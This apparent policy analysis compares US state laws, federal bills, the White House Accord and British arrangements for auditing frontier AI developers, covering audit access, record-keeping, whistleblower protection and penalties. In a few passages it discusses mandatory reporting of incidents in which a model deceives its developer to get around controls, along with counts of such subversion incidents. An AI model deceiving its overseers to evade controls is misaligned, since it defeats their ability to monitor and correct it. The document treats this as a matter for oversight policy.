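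The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year from 2028. A developer counts as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. DLA Piper (2026) noted in July that no other AI law in the United States required a third-party audit, although Virginia had told its officials to study a system of independent verifiers.

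The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks. This means checking whether the company published a framework on the required topics and followed it. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls. The Act does not define any internal indicators, so an auditor would have a clear duty to examine one only if the company had included it in its framework.

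Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for acceleration, so an auditor under the Illinois law could check whether the company followed its own procedure for deciding if it had reached that threshold. If a rival's framework only promised to "monitor the effects of automation", its auditor would have almost nothing to test. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. They can also revise precise ones if they publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

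The Act's access rules are reasonable but incomplete. The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the task, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the Act does not mention access to staff or systems. A company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor could still rate a sample of tasks under these restrictions, but they would make it harder for anyone to check the ratings later.

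The rules on records are weaker. A company must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards. It must also keep for five years any text it redacts from published documents. The Act does not require it to keep the agent logs or compute ledgers behind its figures, so it could delete August's logs in September without breaking these rules.

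State officials will also see less than the auditor does. The company receives the report first, redacts it, and sends it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If these officials ask for access, the report they get is also redacted. The Act exempts any unredacted audit reports they hold from public records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected that they might obtain some, but it did not give them a clear right to do so.

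Whistleblower protection has a similar gap. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and protects them when they report a danger or a violation to state or federal officials, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. That list does not include outside auditors, though a short amendment could add them. On its face, the provision would not have protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR, which he says OpenAI gave as the reason for dismissing him.

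Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is little more than the cost of a year's agent use by one median OpenAI researcher at October's rate. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines.

Illinois also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The ban might cover wording such as "not yet by a factor of 2" in Anthropic's August risk report. However, it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and Anthropic could point to a central estimate just below 2. Because developers have no duty to publish the figure, the ban also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise them to say nothing about it.

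The part of Illinois's law that comes closest to requiring an indicator is its rules on incidents. Developers must report within 72 hours if a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. From 2029 the state will publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. These totals resemble the count of subversion incidents that Chan and colleagues proposed, but the threshold for reporting is much higher. Companies will initially decide which cases meet it, so two companies with identical agents could report very different numbers.

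California's SB 53 requires no audit. An earlier draft would have required one from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The summaries could include useful figures about automation and monitoring, but the law does not require any, and officials can test little in a summary of a company's own assessment. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. Informants do have one advantage in California. According to Wilson Sonsini, covered employees there can sue over retaliation themselves.

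Two other California measures concern the verifiers. AB 1405 deals with a state register of AI auditors and gives people a way to report misconduct by them, but it does not require frontier developers to give registered auditors access. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI companies, with some protection from lawsuits for companies that volunteered. Because certification was voluntary, a company worried about a bad result could have stayed out.

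New York's RAISE Act likewise does not require audits or define any internal indicators. It creates an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long examined banks and insurers. The office could become good at reading technical records, but only if the law lets it demand them.

### The federal government

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is the main federal commitment on audits, but nobody can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Each company decides what its auditor examines, what the auditor can access and what is published of the result, so OpenAI can count its four narrow assessments towards the commitment. The six signatories also agreed to establish standards, which could eventually include definitions of indicators.

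Some older federal powers would reach further. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions about their business even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC used this power to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. It could send every frontier developer the same questionnaire, with its own definition of the share of compute used for safety, and publish the combined figure. It would still need technical staff to check the answers, and new leadership could drop the project.

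The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would go much further than either. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and showed that the bill was before two House committees in early September. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

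The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to undergo a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. This tier starts at $1 billion of spending on AI development and $50 million of revenue over three years. The wording on access is better than in Illinois because auditors could examine "all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information they reasonably need. They could therefore interview the people who rated the tasks as well as read the ratings.

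Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company keeps catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use, at an acceptable level. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information overturned an earlier finding. Each report would go to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first.

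The bill would also address several problems that arose in 2026. The government could see the unredacted report and supporting materials on request. If an official thought a public redaction went too far, a new Under Secretary for AI Security would have 30 days to decide whether the bill allowed the redaction. Verifiers would have to describe any material limit on their access. A company that refused them records could be fined up to $1 million a day, whereas Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

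The bill leaves definitions to the verifiers. Each licence applicant would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary would judge whether they were adequate. If one verifier measured automation by tasks and another by hours, their clients' figures would be no more comparable than those companies publish now. Verifiers also have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is far harder than checking whether 26% is correct, and two competent teams could easily disagree.

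Records are another weak point. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight under the bill would begin too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification. The bill requires companies and verifiers to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for five years. But a log that no verifier has yet used is not supporting material, so a company could delete it. Violating the five-year requirement carries no fine, because the section that lists punishable violations omits the subsection on record-keeping. It includes a neighboring subsection instead, which lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and imposes no duty on companies. This is probably a drafting error, since other cross-references in the bill also do not match its numbering. A court could still order a company to keep the records.

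Verifiers would gain more protection than people who want to report a problem. Members of the public could report serious incidents confidentially, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no section that protects employees from retaliation. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless a victim proved wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The only penalty a careless verifier would risk is losing its licence.

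According to the same summary, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits or incident reporting for frontier AI, and it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A single national rule would spare companies much duplicated work. However, if the Under Secretary never defined any indicators, the states probably could not do so instead.

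### Britain

Britain has no law that requires frontier developers to report internal indicators or admit an auditor. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. This arrangement has worked well enough for the institute to become one of the world's most capable evaluators, but the institute cannot compel a company to show it a compute ledger. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

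The table compares the regimes on the five powers.

| Regime | Definitions | Records | Auditors | Secrets and informants | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only training compute and energy use | Technical documentation, with no clear duty to keep raw logs | The Commission or its experts can evaluate a model | Strict secrecy; whistleblower rules that mainly help staff in the EU | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
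| Illinois SB 315 | No internal indicator | Audit reports and redacted text, but not raw logs | Yearly from 2028, on the company's own framework | Redactions apply to regulators too; no protection for talking to the auditor | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No internal indicator | No duty to keep raw logs | None required | Confidential filings; California lets covered staff sue over retaliation | Up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
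| White House Accord | None yet | Left to the company | Promised, on terms the company accepts | Left to the company | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Each verifier proposes its own metrics | Reports and supporting materials for five years | Yearly audits, and licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Government can see unredacted assessments; no section on retaliation | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
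| Britain | None | None required | By agreement | By agreement | None |

### Proposals to require indicators

In September, OpenAI called on Congress to enact mandatory national safety requirements and on developers to write industry standards together. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company also supports the FRONTIER Act's third-party audits, though not the whole bill. OpenAI also wants developers to be required to report indicators of how far AI is improving itself, like those in its own research-acceleration reports.

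OpenAI has something to gain from the disclosure duty it has asked for. Its rivals would have to reveal as much as it does, and its own measures, flaws included, might become the template for theirs. But because OpenAI already collects the data and requested the duty, it could not easily claim later that compliance is impossible.

Toner and colleagues at CSET set out several options without settling on one. Participants in the workshop behind their report generally favoured more transparency but disagreed about how much of it should be mandatory. The report suggests two tiers, with detailed figures for the government and more general ones for the public. Companies could share the detailed figures voluntarily through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If that failed, the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad powers over industry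 for national defence, or Congress could create a new reporting duty.

In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order companies to report large training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. An executive order can create a reporting duty quickly, but it is a poor basis for an indicator that is useful mainly when collected without interruption over several years.

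CSET also recommends whistleblower protection written for AI companies. Most existing rules protect people who report illegal conduct, so an employee who sees something alarming but legal may decide to keep quiet. Mandatory indicators would help indirectly. A company currently breaks no specific reporting rule by leaving a group of agents out of its monitoring figures. If the law required those figures, the omission would be a violation, and more of the existing protections would cover anyone who reported it.

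Chan and colleagues at GovAI still offer the most specific list of figures for governments. They would have companies report four of their 14 proposed metrics confidentially. Governments would need such data to decide whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, or where to set a regulatory threshold. Chan and colleagues also argue that the metrics are most useful in combination. For example, if AI's part in major decisions and the number of defects in its work rose together, that would be much more worrying than either rise alone. A law that required only the indicator that is cheapest to collect would therefore lose much of the benefit.

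These proposals fit together fairly well. Parliament or Congress could set the reporting subjects by statute and leave the definitions to an agency, which would revise them every year or two. Companies would report confidentially every quarter, keep the underlying records for a fixed period, and admit an agency-approved auditor. The public would receive totals and the auditor's conclusions.

The FRONTIER Act would need little change to do much of this. The Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for assessments and could demand "additional information" in the report each very large developer must submit after an assessment. A regulation under those two provisions might require every verifier to check a small common set of indicators and let verifiers choose their other methods. But the sponsors describe the Under Secretary's rule-making authority as narrow, and a company could challenge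 such a regulation in court. Adding a sentence to the bill that explicitly authorises the regulation would settle the matter.

### The objections

One argument for self-policing is that it is faster. METR's assessment at Anthropic took less than three months from start to publication, whereas Illinois's first audits will take place in 2028. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in January 2027, the licensing rules would be due in July, and the largest companies would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so the first regular assessment might well not arrive until late 2028. At the current pace of AI research, an indicator defined in 2026 may be useless by then.

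Compulsion can also reduce what officials learn. Participants in CSET's workshop who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that lawyers may gain more say over each answer once disclosure becomes a legal duty. An engineer who would have told an official informally that the monitoring figures look odd might instead send a lawyer-reviewed paragraph with no useful information. Officials can keep informal channels open alongside formal reports and use gentler methods such as invited testimony.

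These are good reasons to start with few duties and short deadlines, but weaker reasons to impose no duties, because companies share most willingly when the news is good. Voluntary access worked at Anthropic in 2026, while OpenAI narrowed what its chief executive had promised, and no regulator could do anything about it. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, a group that wants to slow AI development, told CBS News that companies "probably aren't going to do it without the government stepping in". Some companies have done part of it, but the public cannot count on them to continue.

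A law might also lock in a bad measure. A statute from 2023 would probably have required companies to report benchmark scores that all of today's models reach. One from early 2026 might have required them to report the share of code that AI writes, which is much less informative to an official once it passes 80%. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, praises the FRONTIER Act for not writing one particular testing method into law. Fathom prefers to let verifiers compete and to have the government revoke the licences of those whose work fails in practice.

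Competition among verifiers should produce better methods, but their results can be compared only if they use common ones. The agency could reduce this conflict by standardising only a few figures, perhaps five, and letting verifiers add their own. Putting the definitions in regulations with expiry dates would mostly prevent outdated ones from staying in force, because the agency would have to replace each definition or lose it. The agency might let a definition lapse through neglect, but a missing indicator seems less harmful than a misleading one that companies keep optimising for years.

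A shortage of auditors threatens smaller companies more than the fees do. Brundage and colleagues put the upper end of the cost of an audit at the first assurance level at perhaps $600,000. That is about 0.12% of annual revenue for a company just above Illinois's threshold of $500 million. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece in the newsletter Amuse on X, gives more weight to the risk that only a handful of assessors will qualify. If each appointment took nine months, the shortage could keep a new laboratory out of the market as effectively as a ban. The concern is fair, since few people can do this work.

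The FRONTIER Act would partly address the shortage of experts. Only very large developers would need a licensed verifier, verifiers could subcontract specialist work, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the market had enough verifiers. Representative Josh Gottheimer would instead have the government do the review, because he thinks third-party audits alone are not enough. This would avoid relying on a private market, but the government would still have to recruit scarce experts at government salaries.

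To spare small companies, both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act define a large developer partly by revenue. But a well-funded company that sold nothing and used its best models only to speed up its own research would fall below both limits, however much it spent. Such a company could be the most important one to watch. For internal indicators, spending on compute would be a better test than revenue.

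The same bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Developers are learning to reach the same capability with less compute, so a company that became efficient enough could train a highly capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations. The regulator would then have to ask Congress to lower the compute threshold.

Foreign companies are the hardest to compel. The EU can apply its AI Act to foreign providers that want European customers because it controls access to its market. The United States could use similar leverage to gain some power over foreign developers that do business there, but it would have little over a Chinese company that releases its model's weights for anyone to download and never opens an American office. Such a company could ignore a fine, and blocking its website would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

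Reporting an indicator to a regulator doesn't slow a company's research much, and rivals need not see the figures if the regulator keeps them secret. Supporters of self-policing can fairly object that strict domestic rules would burden only the companies that obey them, but this objection has more force against a binding limit on development, which would hold back one side while the other continued. For foreign companies that refuse to join voluntary schemes, Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider using their intelligence services. An intelligence estimate could indicate roughly how much compute a foreign developer has. It is unlikely to show how much of the developer's research its own models lead, so any international comparison of that share would need the other government's consent.
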